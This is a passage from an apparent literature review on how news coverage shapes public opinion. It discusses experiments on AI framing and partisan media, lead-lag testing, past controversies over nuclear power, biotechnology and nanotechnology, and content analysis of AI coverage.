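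### Small outlets and a randomly chosen week

King, Schneer and White (2017) avoided the artificial setting by running their experiment with real news outlets. In each round, two to five outlets published articles on one subject, such as immigration or jobs, in a randomly chosen week. The researchers compared that week with one without the articles.

*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* reports an average increase in discussion of 62.7%, or 13,166 extra social media posts. Harvard Gazette reported that discussion rose by more than 62 percent, which is easy to misread because the percentage compares a week's extra posts with a normal day's posts. A normal day must have had about 21,000 posts (13,166 / 0.627) and a normal week about 147,000, so the articles raised the week's discussion by about 9%. That is still a lot for a handful of mostly small outlets,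 and it makes it more plausible that a grant for a few extra AI stories could get people talking about AI, regardless of the stories' content.

The balance of opinion in the discussion also moved by several percentage points, according to the Gazette. This could happen without anyone changing their mind. If 100 posts are evenly split and the articles prompt 10 more people to post, all on the same side, that side's share rises from 50% to about 55%. The outlets' followers may be especially likely to respond this way. The Media Consortium, a network of independent outlets, holds that such outlets have loyal readers who are eager to push national conversations on social media (MediaShift, 2017). But King and colleagues found similar effects across different parts of the population, which suggests that the increase did not come only from a few activists.

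### Paying people to change their news

Researchers used Fox News's gradual entry into cable markets to estimate its effect on whole towns, where most residents did not watch it. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) studied regular Fox News viewers and paid some of them to watch CNN instead.

According to Columbia Journalism Review (2022), Broockman and Kalla started with registered voters who watched at least 500 minutes of Fox News a month and less than 30 minutes of CNN, then narrowed these to about 800 people. Of these, 92% called themselves Republicans, and the group reported watching 14 hours of Fox News a week. More than 300 were in the group paid $15 an hour to switch to CNN, and they took regular quizzes on what they had watched. They averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week, which cost almost $90 a week per person.

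A month of CNN taught these viewers things they had not known and moderated their attitudes, even though they were a very settled audience. Broockman and Kalla attribute much of this to partisan coverage filtering, which Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, summarises as networks reporting information selectively, depending on whether it helps their side. Anderson and McLaren warned about this kind of slant in their model, because viewers can't easily allow for facts they have never heard.

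Broockman told The College Fix that the participants returned to Fox News, and to their earlier beliefs, once the payments stopped. Their new beliefs may have faded by themselves, or watching Fox News again may have reversed them. Broockman has also said, according to PolitiFact, that partisan media are powerful partly because their audiences don't want to watch anything else. Few of these viewers would have watched six hours of CNN a week without being paid.

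*Does the Media Matter?* (Gerber, Karlan and Bergan, 2009) reports a less intrusive experiment. Before Virginia's 2005 election for governor, the researchers gave randomly chosen households a free subscription to the Washington Post or the conservative Washington Times, which people could read or throw away. Those who received either newspaper were more likely to support the Democratic candidate than those who received neither, though their political knowledge and stated opinions were no different.

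If slant had driven the result, the two newspapers should have pushed readers in opposite directions. More news of any kind may have hurt the Republicans, perhaps because much of that autumn's news was bad for a Republican president. Similarly, a newspaper that is friendly to the AI industry may still make its readers anxious if it reports every large round of layoffs that companies blame on AI.

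### True and false stories on a German news site

Experiments on a real news site can show which kinds of belief a story can change. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments run with Focus Online, a German site that reaches about 45% of the country's adult internet users at least once a month. The experiments took place between December 2022 and October 2023, each with between 3,251 and 4,296 of the site's readers.

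Volunteers browsed what looked like the usual home page. In the crime experiment, some saw a true story at the top saying that crime in Germany had fallen for the fifth year in a row, while others saw a false version saying that it had risen. Two other groups saw either the true or the false story as a paid advertisement from an invented website called TruthExpress.de. When readers tried to click or scroll, the experiment ended and they answered three questions. The researchers then told them what was false.

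Of the people who saw the true story, 68.5% said that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one, a gap of 33.3 points. The advertisement produced a gap of 23.7 points, even though nobody had heard of the website. Yet readers of the false story felt no less safe walking alone after dark, and their views on facial recognition in public places hardly differed. In the experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, the effects were also large on factual beliefs and close to zero on attitudes and policy views.

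The null results partly reflect the questions asked, since someone can learn that crime is falling and have no reason to think differently about facial recognition. But the pattern suggests that a single story about AI would change a reader's estimate of how many jobs AI has destroyed much more readily than her view of whether governments should restrict it. The advertisement result also fits poorly with the Bovitz, Druckman and Lupia model, in which people ignore a source unless they have reason to think it will inform them. These readers learned almost as much from a source they knew nothing about, or were misled almost as badly by it.

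### One sentence about AI, or four hundred words

Experiments on how framing affects opinion about AI have used texts of very different lengths. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used one sentence for each frame. In March 2020, the researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults, who all read a definition of AI. One group then read that some people say AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read that some people say AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and could spell the end of humanity. A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

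Support for the development of AI was 58% among people who read neither sentence, 59% among those who read the hopeful one, and 55% among those who read the frightening one. As a persuasion rate, the frightening sentence turned away 3 of every 58 supporters, or about 5%. That is close to the lower estimates for Fox News, but here the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Bingaman and colleagues based their main analysis on an index from 0 to 4 that combined support for developing and funding AI with opposition to banning it. The average was 2.50 among people who read no sentence, 2.59 among those who read only the hopeful one and 2.41 among those who read only the frightening one. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening groups was statistically significant, and it was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. People who read both sentences averaged 2.55, close to the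 average for those who read neither.

They also showed some people pictures, which had no clear effect alone but mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful sentence with images of Apple's Siri and an Amazon smart speaker, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the frightening sentence with villainous machines from the Terminator and Avengers films. These are the highest and lowest of 16 small groups of about 120 people each, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, newspapers often illustrate AI stories with film robots, and the words and pictures together may affect readers more than either would alone.

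In May 2024 a research team funded by Georgia State University surveyed 3,165 Americans using something closer to a newspaper article. The survey again started with a definition of AI. One group read a 426-word mock article entitled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which covered health care, work, public safety and education. Another read a 405-word article that stressed the risks in the same areas. For example, the optimistic article described AI tutors that would adapt to each pupil, and the pessimistic one described children who no longer learned to write.

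The researchers measured answers on scales from 1 to 7. The optimistic article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, and the pessimistic one lowered it by 0.67. The paper reports the same two figures for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error. The pessimistic article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the optimistic one did not clearly change it. People who read about AI's risks also became less confident that science solves more problems than it creates.

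The researchers may have distorted these numbers by removing anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with the article. This rule could not apply to the control group, which had no article. The control group had 1,330 people and the article groups had 829 and 877, more than a third fewer. If the groups started out equal, the rule probably removed many people who cared little about AI, so those who stayed no longer match the control group. The comparison between the two article groups is more reliable because the rule applied to both. Their support for development differed by 0.91 points.

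The pessimistic article had by far the larger effect, although many Americans already had a negative view of AI by 2024. The Influence Theorem implies that alarming news should have less influence on an audience that already expects harm. The result is compatible with the theorem because a seven-point scale records a move from worried to very worried, but the model counts that move as influence only if it changes what the person does.

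### Energy, extinction and the near future

AI's effect on the environment is a useful subject for an experiment because few people have a firm view of it. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each of four groups was given one paragraph. The positive paragraph cited an estimate that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by more with other measures. The negative one cited an estimate that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does.

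On a scale from −100 to 100, people who read nothing rated AI's effect on the environment 8.5 on average. The positive paragraph raised this by 20.5 points and the negative one lowered it by 29.4. Readers also rated, on the same scale, how the text portrayed AI's effect. If they answered that question first, some may have repeated the text's position as their own.

Opinions on policy moved less. The negative paragraph raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5.4 points. Support was 4.2 points lower among readers of the positive paragraph, which could be due to chance, although the paper's abstract lists it as a finding. The positive paragraph raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, perhaps because it was about energy use in buildings. Readers of the negative paragraph expected to use chatbots less, but were not clearly less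 willing to buy AI-equipped fridges or thermostats.

Brodeur and colleagues also varied the source. Half of the texts credited the information to a scientist or scientific study and half to a news article. Of all the answers they collected, only the one about fridges differed between the two. But the texts were otherwise nearly identical and named no particular scientist or newspaper, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would believe warnings from Fox News and the New York Times equally.

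Some critics say that stories about AI destroying humanity distract the public from present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, all about catastrophe, all about present harms or all about benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts differed in content but not in style.

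The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31, but this estimate was less certain. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests the headlines may have distracted them from present harms, but the larger third experiment found no such fall.

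Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, three or four on average would pass the usual significance threshold by chance, so the failure to replicate the fall matters more than its original size. They conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

This is good evidence that fearing one kind of danger does not make readers worry less about the other. But the critics also argue that newspaper space and parliamentary time are limited, so a story about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software. The experiments did not test this, because participants could rate one danger highly without lowering their ratings of the others.

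People in every group rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and got similar results. They argue that lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health arouse more concern than extinction. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they were looking for effective messages, not measuring the effect of ordinary coverage. Turning concern into political action may be harder than raising it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, conclude that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people.

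Even balanced articles can make people more worried about AI. In *Temporal Framing in Balanced News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Public Attitudes*, Choi (2024) used coverage that gave both the advantages and disadvantages of AI and varied whether the effects would come in the near or distant future. Readers saw greater risks when the effects were near, but not greater benefits. An editor could therefore increase worry without slanting the selection of arguments, by printing more about near-term effects and less about distant ones.

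### Comparing the sizes

These researchers used different scales, so the table gives each effect as a percentage of the scale's length. For example, a move from 3 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 covers one sixth of it, or 17%. The measure is rough because answers are more spread out on some scales than on others. Each figure is the difference from a group that read no such text.

| Experiment | Text | Opinion measured | Positive text | Negative text |
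|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | One sentence | Support for AI | +2 (unclear) | −2 (unclear) |
| Mock articles, May 2024 | About 400 words | Support for developing AI | +4 | −11 |
| Mock articles, May 2024 | About 400 words | Support for regulation | No clear effect | +4 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | One paragraph | AI helps the environment | +10 | −15 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | One paragraph | Support for stricter rules | −2 (unclear) | +3 |
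| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | AI could cause a catastrophe | Not compared here | +3 to +7 |

The texts had the largest effects on the beliefs they directly addressed, such as whether AI is good for the environment. Support for regulation moved by 3 or 4% at most. The German experiments showed a similar contrast between facts and policy. The length of a text seems to matter less than how much people already think about its subject, since one paragraph on energy moved opinion further than 400 words on AI in general.

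Negative texts also tended to have more effect than positive ones. The texts may not have been equally strong, though, so this doesn't necessarily mean that people are more sensitive to bad news about AI. For instance, Brodeur and colleagues' negative paragraph was about AI as a whole, while the positive one was mainly about buildings.

### What forced exposure leaves out

In all of the AI experiments, participants read a text that researchers gave them, and many would never have opened it otherwise. The Bovitz, Druckman and Lupia model helps show how much this could matter, because paying people to read removes the burden of following the news.

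In the earlier example, 100 people have estimates of an AI danger spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a report of the danger changed the behaviour of 40 of them when following the news cost .1. An experiment would find that 50 people change, because it would also make the 10 people below .1 read the report. With a cost of .4, only the 10 people between .4 and .5 would change in ordinary life, but the experiment would still find 50. The effect in the experiment would then be five times the effect in ordinary life, even if the researcher measures it correctly.

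Similarly, political scientists have found that people avoid unfamiliar news outlets, but when an experiment exposes people to these outlets' stories, the stories change opinions about as much as the same news from established outlets. This fits with the German readers' willingness to believe TruthExpress.de. An obscure website full of AI disaster stories might be quite persuasive and still have little influence, because hardly anyone visits it.

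Forced exposure can also hide an effect. Bingaman and colleagues showed each person one sentence once, while somebody who reads the news daily may see hundreds of stories about AI in a year. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, observe that the average news consumer finds it almost impossible to avoid coverage of AI. A control group in 2024 had therefore already seen a lot of both praise and warnings, and the experiment measured only the effect of one more article. If earlier coverage had already frightened everyone it could frighten, one more warning would have no effect, and researchers might wrongly conclude that such news had never mattered.

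Experiments on partisan television have generally found smaller effects than studies of viewers in everyday life. The experiments' short exposure and artificial material may explain the gap, or the other studies may have mistaken viewers' choice of what to watch for an effect of watching it.

The AI experiments also don't show how long effects last, because participants typically answered minutes after reading. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder waited a day, and the viewers in Broockman and Kalla's study changed their opinions over weeks, then changed back. An effect of 0.67 points would be large if it lasted a year but would hardly matter if it disappeared within days. Brodeur and colleagues say that durability and repeated exposure still need study.

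Most of the texts were also one-sided, and rival messages can cancel each other out. People who read both of Bingaman and colleagues' sentences ended up about where they would have been had they read neither, although the effects were so small that the experiment is a weak test. Outside an experiment, someone who reads an alarming article may also hear a colleague praise her new AI assistant. The mock-article study acknowledges that researchers have done little to test arguments for and against AI directly against each other.

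### The experimenter as editor

Bovitz, Druckman and Lupia object that in these experiments the experimenter chooses the news. Their game includes decisions by a reporter, an editor and an owner, and a laboratory experiment skips those decisions. It can show that a frightening article would influence readers, but not that any newspaper would print it.

The effect of coverage depends on the mixture of articles that editors choose. If the effects of the mock articles simply added up, a newspaper would have to print almost three optimistic articles for every pessimistic one to leave support for developing AI unchanged (0.67 / 0.24 = 2.8). Effects rarely add up so neatly, but the same two articles could raise or lower support for AI depending on how often each appeared. The experiments do not measure how often newspapers print each kind of article, which may itself depend on what readers want.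 Researchers choose the articles at random to remove readers' influence on editors, so they can be sure that the articles caused the change.

King, Schneer and White's trial comes closest to meeting the objection. The outlets' own journalists wrote the articles, on subjects the researchers had approved, for their usual readers, who could ignore them. But the outlets had agreed to publish in a week that the researchers picked at random. The trial therefore measures what happens when several small outlets write about the same subject, not how often they would do so unprompted. It also cannot identify leading in the model's sense, because the owners' and editors' own motives did not determine when the stories ran.

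## Which moved first in earlier cases: politics, nuclear power, biotechnology and nanotechnology

Newspaper archives show what editors printed outside experiments. For politics, nuclear power and genetic engineering, both the archives and opinion polls go back decades, and researchers compare the two by date to see whether coverage or opinion changed first.

### Testing which series moved first

Suppose a researcher knows how many newspaper articles about AI dangers appeared each month, and what share of adults said each month that AI worried them. With a lead-lag test, another name for the Granger test that Wlezien and Soroka used, she can find out whether past coverage helps to predict worry. She proceeds as follows:

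1. She checks that neither series simply climbs or falls throughout, because any two things that rise for years will seem related. If one does, she uses monthly changes instead of levels.
2. She decides how far back to look, say two months.
3. She predicts each month's worry from worry in the previous two months, then adds up the squared errors. Suppose they total 200 over 60 months.
4. She makes the predictions again, this time also using the number of articles in the previous two months. Suppose the errors now total 160.
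5. She checks whether chance could easily have produced this improvement.
6. She swaps the two series and repeats the exercise, to see whether past worry helps to predict coverage.

For the fifth step she calculates

*F* = ((200 − 160) / 2) / (160 / 55) = 6.9

The 2 is the number of article counts she added. The 55 is the 60 months minus the five quantities she had to estimate. If past coverage didn't help to predict worry, *F* would exceed about 3.2 only one time in twenty, so she concludes that it helps. If past worry doesn't help to predict coverage, coverage moved first.

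That would still not show that coverage caused the worry. Suppose that only AI accidents affect coverage and worry. Each accident produces ten articles in the month it happens and adds two points to the worried share a month later, because people hear about accidents slowly, from colleagues. Worry in any month is then exactly 0.2 times the number of articles in the month before, so past coverage predicts worry perfectly even though no article has frightened anyone. An editor who anticipates readers' worries can produce much the same pattern.

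The test can also miss a real effect. If an article frightens readers within a week but the pollster asks only once a month, that month's poll may already include the effect, so the earlier coverage does not improve the prediction of the next month's worry. Wlezien and Soroka acknowledge that their yearly test of news about defence, welfare and health spending hides some effects in this way.

When events drive both coverage and opinion, one remedy is to include the events in the equation, so that coverage is credited only with the part of opinion that events don't predict. Wlezien and Soroka could do this because the government publishes what it spends. No single figure like a budget sums up a year's events in AI.

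### Television news and changes in policy opinion

Page, Shapiro and Dempsey (1987), in *What Moves Public Opinion?*, studied 80 questions about American policy that a polling organisation had asked twice in identical words, on average about three months apart. Research assistants read summaries of the television news, usually from one randomly chosen network a day, from two months before the first poll until the second. Each time a story reported that someone had said or done something about the policy, the assistants noted who it was and scored the statement or action from +2 (clearly in favour) to −2 (clearly against), without knowing how opinion had changed. They scored 10,950 items.

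The researchers then predicted the second poll from the first poll and the news. When they lumped all the news together, it hardly mattered. The results were very different when they separated it by source:

| Who spoke or acted | Change in support per mildly favourable item, in points | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Commentators and reporters | +4.3 | Yes |
| Experts | +3.4 | Yes |
| Opposition party | +0.4 | Borderline |
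| President | +0.3 | No |
| Interest groups | −0.4 | Borderline |
| Courts | −2.0 | Yes |

Page and colleagues report that the first poll and the news together explained more than 90% of the variation in the second poll, but the first poll alone explained more than 85%. The news explained about half of the variation in how much opinion changed, or 41% after adjusting for the large number of variables, which is a more informative result.

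The estimate for commentators is hard to believe. Opinion changed by about 5 points on average between polls, so one mildly favourable remark by a newsreader would have moved opinion almost as much as three months of ordinary events. Page and colleagues call the finding startling and do not think commentators have such power. They suggest that commentary may be a proxy for something broader, such as agreement among journalists or politicians, or a network's slant in its other stories.

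The effect of experts is easier to accept because specific cases support it. Between June and November 1979, support for SALT II, an arms treaty with the Soviet Union, fell by 19% while retired generals and arms specialists spoke out against it. Events such as natural disasters and new unemployment figures had little effect of their own once the researchers allowed for what presidents, experts and commentators said. If the same holds for AI, an announcement of layoffs may affect opinion less than what economists and company heads say about it.

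Page and colleagues found that the news moved first, but their method could not rule out the opposite. They tested only whether news predicted opinion, and they measured opinion only twice per question. If support for a policy began to fall a week after the first poll and commentators responded with criticism, that criticism would still come before the second poll and seem to have caused the fall. Pollsters also tend to ask about a proposal while it is prominent in the news, so the first poll may catch support near its peak. Support fell by an average of 2.7 points between the two polls.

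### News that follows politicians and the public

Habel's *Following the Opinion Leaders?* placed the policy preferences of the New York Times and Wall Street Journal editorial pages on a scale and compared their changes over time with changes among politicians and the public. The newspapers' announced positions had minimal influence. The editorials shifted in response to politicians, which Habel calls a "movable media".

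This may help to explain the suspiciously large effect of television commentary. If commentators, like editorial writers, adopt positions that politicians already hold, an estimate of the commentators' influence will include whatever the politicians achieved through speeches, meetings and other channels that the evening news did not show. But Habel's result concerns the opinion pages of two national newspapers, and the pattern may differ for news pages.

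Politicians may in turn follow the public. Wlezien and Soroka cite a study by Barberá and colleagues, which used the precise timing of Twitter messages to find that legislators tend to take up issues citizens are already discussing. That study was about which issues people discuss, while Habel's was about the positions they take, so together they do not quite show that editorials follow politicians who are themselves following the public.

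Wlezien and Soroka's own study also examined timing within the American budget year. A survey each March asks people whether the government spends too little or too much on each subject, Congress usually decides in the autumn, and newspapers print stories all year. They split each budget year in two and found that coverage in the first half followed the previous year's public opinion, while coverage in the second half followed that year's spending decisions.

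The public also responded to spending. When spending on a subject rose, people tended to want less of an increase the following year, and when it fell they tended to want more. Political scientists compare this to a thermostat. After accounting for this response, Wlezien and Soroka estimated that a one-standard-deviation shift in coverage moved opinion by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for spending. Coverage had a stronger connection with Congress, predicting the next spending decision about as well as public opinion did (0.23 and 0.24), so news may sometimes affect policy without first persuading the public. However, the effects on both opinion and spending decisions disappeared when they added more recent coverage.

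Page and colleagues' television study found that news moved before opinion, Habel found that editorials followed politicians, and Wlezien and Soroka found that news mostly followed both opinion and policy. Part of the disagreement may come from the subjects studied. Many of the questions in the television study concerned proposals that were new to the public, such as a sale of radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia, while Americans had been arguing about welfare for decades. The two later studies are better evidence on who moved first, because they examined influence in more than one direction. The television study is still useful for showing that it matters whose words the news carries.

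### Mazur's hypothesis and nuclear power

In the early 1980s Allan Mazur, a professor at Syracuse University, proposed that the amount of coverage matters more than its content. He argued that when journalists write more about a disputed technology, opposition to it rises, even if the articles are balanced or experts find them reassuring. Mentioning a danger may make it seem more likely. For example, a reader who had never imagined that a power station could leak may start thinking about leaks after reading that engineers have made them very unlikely.

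This conflicts with the Bovitz, Druckman and Lupia model, in which people learn correctly from what they read. The experiment by Bingaman and colleagues doesn't support it either. The effects of a hopeful and a frightening sentence about AI roughly cancelled out there, though one pair of sentences is very different from months of coverage.

Gutteling (2005), in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, points out that Mazur measured public reaction only indirectly. Mazur compared the amount of coverage in a year with measures such as the size of that year's demonstrations or the number of threatening letters. Newspapers cover large demonstrations, so coverage and demonstrations would rise together even if no article had ever turned anyone against nuclear power.

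Polls are a better measure, and they show a large change. In 1971, 58% of Americans said they would be willing to have nuclear power plants in their communities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Power Coverage Focused Morbidly on Risk* (1994). In 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, 28% were willing and 63% were opposed. The article attributes much of the fear to media coverage, especially of the accident. But it also reports that opinion had been turning against nuclear power throughout the 1970s, so the accident and its coverage cannot have started the change.

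Two polls nine years apart are not enough to test the hypothesis, because Mazur also claimed that opposition falls when reporters lose interest. A good test would need frequent polls through several bursts of coverage and several quiet periods.

Analysts also disagree about whether the nuclear coverage was balanced. Mazur found that reporting on Three Mile Island was generally accurate and that most errors came from government and business sources, according to Bowdoin College's *TMI in Media*. But a government task force called the reporting of radiation "abysmally inadequate" and compared many of the reports to a baseball score without the team names. The Center for Media and Public Affairs studied 13 years of nuclear coverage in seven outlets and concluded that it had a strong negative slant. If these critics are right, the nuclear case cannot show how balanced coverage affects opinion,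 because negative articles could simply have persuaded people to oppose nuclear power.

Nuclear power also had frightening associations that most technologies lack. When the psychologist Paul Slovic asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, both groups put nuclear power first, ahead of guns and smoking. Experts put it twentieth, behind swimming and X-rays. According to the Los Angeles Times, any mention of nuclear power reminds people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. More coverage may have brought up a fear that people already had. If so, the same amount of coverage might change opinion much less for a technology without such a history.

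### The stories people told about nuclear power

*Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (Gamson and Modigliani, 1989) traces how television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns framed the technology over several decades. In the early years a single frame, nuclear power as progress, was so dominant that journalists hardly treated it as controversial. The partial meltdown of a reactor near Detroit in 1966 drew little attention.

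By 1979 journalists had other frames. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes two that dominated coverage of Three Mile Island: public accountability, which questioned whether companies and officials could be trusted, and runaway technology, which presented the reactor as beyond anyone's control. Time magazine ran a picture of the plant on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". The comparison with 1966 suggests that an accident's effect depends partly on whether journalists already have a story it fits. This is consistent with Page and colleagues' finding that events moved opinion mainly through what people said about them.

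Gamson and Modigliani saw the news and public opinion as parallel ways in which a society makes sense of an issue, and did not argue that the new frames caused the change in opinion. People use frames from the news but combine them with their own experience and what friends tell them. A frame becomes more common when it fits familiar cultural themes, suits journalists' routines or has powerful sponsors. This makes it hard to tell whether coverage led opinion or followed it, because a frame that already makes sense to the public will also appeal to reporters.

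The 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan shows more clearly what happens when one event affects both coverage and opinion. *Fukushima effects in Germany?* combined an analysis of news content with repeated interviews of the same people, and found that both coverage and attitudes changed. In Switzerland, according to *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, journalists kept writing about the dangers, but within a year they were also giving the benefits about as much attention as before the accident. France, which depends on nuclear power more than any other country, saw no lasting rise in opposition. These differences are hard to reconcile with a simple version of Mazur's hypothesis, since all three countries had heavy coverage of the same disaster.

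### Biotechnology and the taco shells

Coverage of genetic engineering grew enormously without a comparable rise in American opposition. *Biotechnology and the American Media* (Nisbet and Lewenstein, 2002) found that scientific progress and economic promise dominated coverage in the New York Times and Newsweek from 1970 to 1999. According to *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006), early coverage was sparse and positive, which helped the industry obtain favourable rules in the 1980s. *Mass media framing of biotechnology news* (Marks, Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues, 2007) compared coverage of medical and agricultural biotechnology in the American and British press over 12 years, and found that agricultural coverage was positive at first and became more negative in the late 1990s.

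In 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected that StarLink, a genetically modified corn that regulators had approved only for animals, was getting into human food. He sent Taco Bell shells to a laboratory, which found StarLink in them, and then searched a newspaper database for a reporter who might be interested. The Washington Post published the story on September 18, and Kraft recalled the shells four days later. Aventis, which had developed the corn, dismissed three senior executives and faced losses of $100 million by one estimate.

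Press coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record, but polls showed little public concern. Nisbet and Huge offer several reasons. The disputed presidential election in Florida drew attention away from the subject. Editors mostly assigned it to business and science reporters, who wrote about recalls and regulations instead of treating it as a political scandal. Federal agencies, where technical arguments usually win, also kept control of the subject. Opponents of nuclear power, by contrast, had moved decisions into Congress and other political settings, where ethical and social arguments carry more weight. A record number of articles can still be small compared with the number about the biggest stories, and most readers may have seen only one or two.

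Gutteling tested whether Mazur's hypothesis held for biotechnology, using media content and direct measures of public reaction in a single study. The data did not support the hypothesis.

Ten Eyck (2005), in *The media and public opinion on genetics and biotechnology*, also found little connection between coverage and opinion. The New York Times and the Washington Post published 746 articles on genetics and biotechnology in 1991 and 1,921 in 2001. Ten Eyck analysed 2,000 articles from the ten years up to 2001 and compared them with a survey of 855 adults that ended in early 2003. Even strong slants in the newspapers did not predict what people thought. But a single survey can't show how opinion changed, and only 32% of the eligible people reached completed it. Ten Eyck says he was not looking for causes. The finding is mostly a reason not to treat two prestigious newspapers as a guide to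 public opinion.

These results are surprising because biotechnology looks like a subject on which the news should have great influence. *News coverage of biotechnology debates* (2003) argues that it should, because science and technology rarely affect people's lives in obvious ways in the short term and people have few other sources of expert information about them. But the news can influence people this way only if they pay attention to it.

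### Judging nanotechnology without knowing much about it

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, let researchers study public opinion as it was forming. *The Public and Nanotechnology* (Scheufele and Lewenstein, 2005) reports a national telephone survey in which people knew very little about the subject but had opinions about its risks, its benefits and whether the government should fund it. Scheufele and Lewenstein argue that it makes sense for busy people to judge a new technology by shortcuts instead of learning the science. The mass media supplied many of these shortcuts. People who followed science news tended to be more supportive, and their reading mattered more than their knowledge. Someone who has seen many articles promising that tiny machines will cure diseases may support funding without being able to say what nanotechnology is.

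People who already like science may read more about it and also favour a new branch of it, so the reading may not have caused the support.

The opposing view is that people's values decide what they take from the news. In *Religiosity as a Perceptual Filter* (2008), Brossard, Scheufele and colleagues found that strongly religious people were less supportive of funding nanotechnology. Greater knowledge of nanotechnology was associated with greater support mainly among less religious people, so the two groups seem to have interpreted the same facts differently.

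*Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment on about 1,850 Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Some read a short, balanced account of its possible benefits and risks, and the others did not. People with different values held similar views if they had not read the account. Among those who had, people who valued free markets and respect for authority became more favourable, while people who valued equality and collective responsibility became more worried.

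This is evidence against Mazur's hypothesis as a general rule, since balanced information polarized people instead of making them all more wary. It doesn't show that news has no effect, because the two groups differed only after reading, though values determined which way each person moved.

It also shows a weakness in studies that track national averages. Suppose half the country holds each set of values, and a year of articles about a new technology raises worry by 10 points in one half and lowers it by 10 points in the other. The national average does not change. A researcher running a lead-lag test on that average would conclude that coverage had no effect, although it had changed many people's minds.

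### When coverage ran ahead of opinion

Coverage led public opinion most clearly on proposals that people had not thought much about, when experts or other trusted sources told them something unexpected. According to Page and colleagues, new information changes a person's view of a policy only if she receives it, understands it, sees that it bears on the policy, finds that it conflicts with what she believed, and trusts its source. The testimony against SALT II could meet all five conditions. News about welfare spending seldom conflicted with what Americans believed, and it mostly followed public opinion.

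The StarLink story was new and alarming, but too few people seem to have noticed or cared. Coverage of a technology probably changes opinion only if newspapers treat the technology as a political question, in enough stories to reach people who don't read the business pages. It took opponents of nuclear power years to get that kind of coverage.

Coverage also has to continue for its effect to last. In the television study, each mildly favourable item in the two months before the first poll was associated with a fall of about 0.3 points in support by the second. Page and colleagues attribute this to people forgetting or discounting old news. A researcher who measured opinion only right after a burst of articles would record the rise in support but not the later fall.

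It is less clear whether any coverage ran ahead of public opinion on nuclear power, the technology that most resembles AI in the fears it arouses. Americans were turning against nuclear power before Three Mile Island, while journalists were also ceasing to treat it simply as progress. To determine which moved first, researchers would need frequent polls from the early 1970s and a record of both how much journalists wrote about nuclear power and how they framed it. For AI, it would likewise help to know when newspapers began to cover it as a political subject instead of leaving it to technology reporters.

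## What AI coverage has contained

Major newspapers began to treat AI as a political subject in the second half of the 2010s. Researchers know this from content analysis, in which they collect articles and classify each one by the same rules. This method is more reliable than memory, but its results depend heavily on the choice of articles and rules.

### How researchers classify articles

In *Covering AI in Danish business*, three Danish journalists, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), studied what the country's media published in 2025 about AI in Danish companies. They searched a news archive for articles that mentioned AI near the top, contained a word for business and concerned Denmark, then read all 1,189 results. Of these, 498 were about AI in a Danish company, 83 were copies of those articles, and 608 were about something else. Counting search results would therefore have more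 than doubled the apparent amount of coverage.

They also wrote a codebook, a set of definitions for sorting the articles, and tested it by separately classifying the same ten articles. At first they used five grades of tone, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the articles. They agreed more often after reducing the grades to positive, neutral and negative, but three grades cannot separate mild concern from alarm, so they cannot show whether coverage is alarmist.

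Coders who use one label most of the time will often agree by luck. Many researchers therefore report Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

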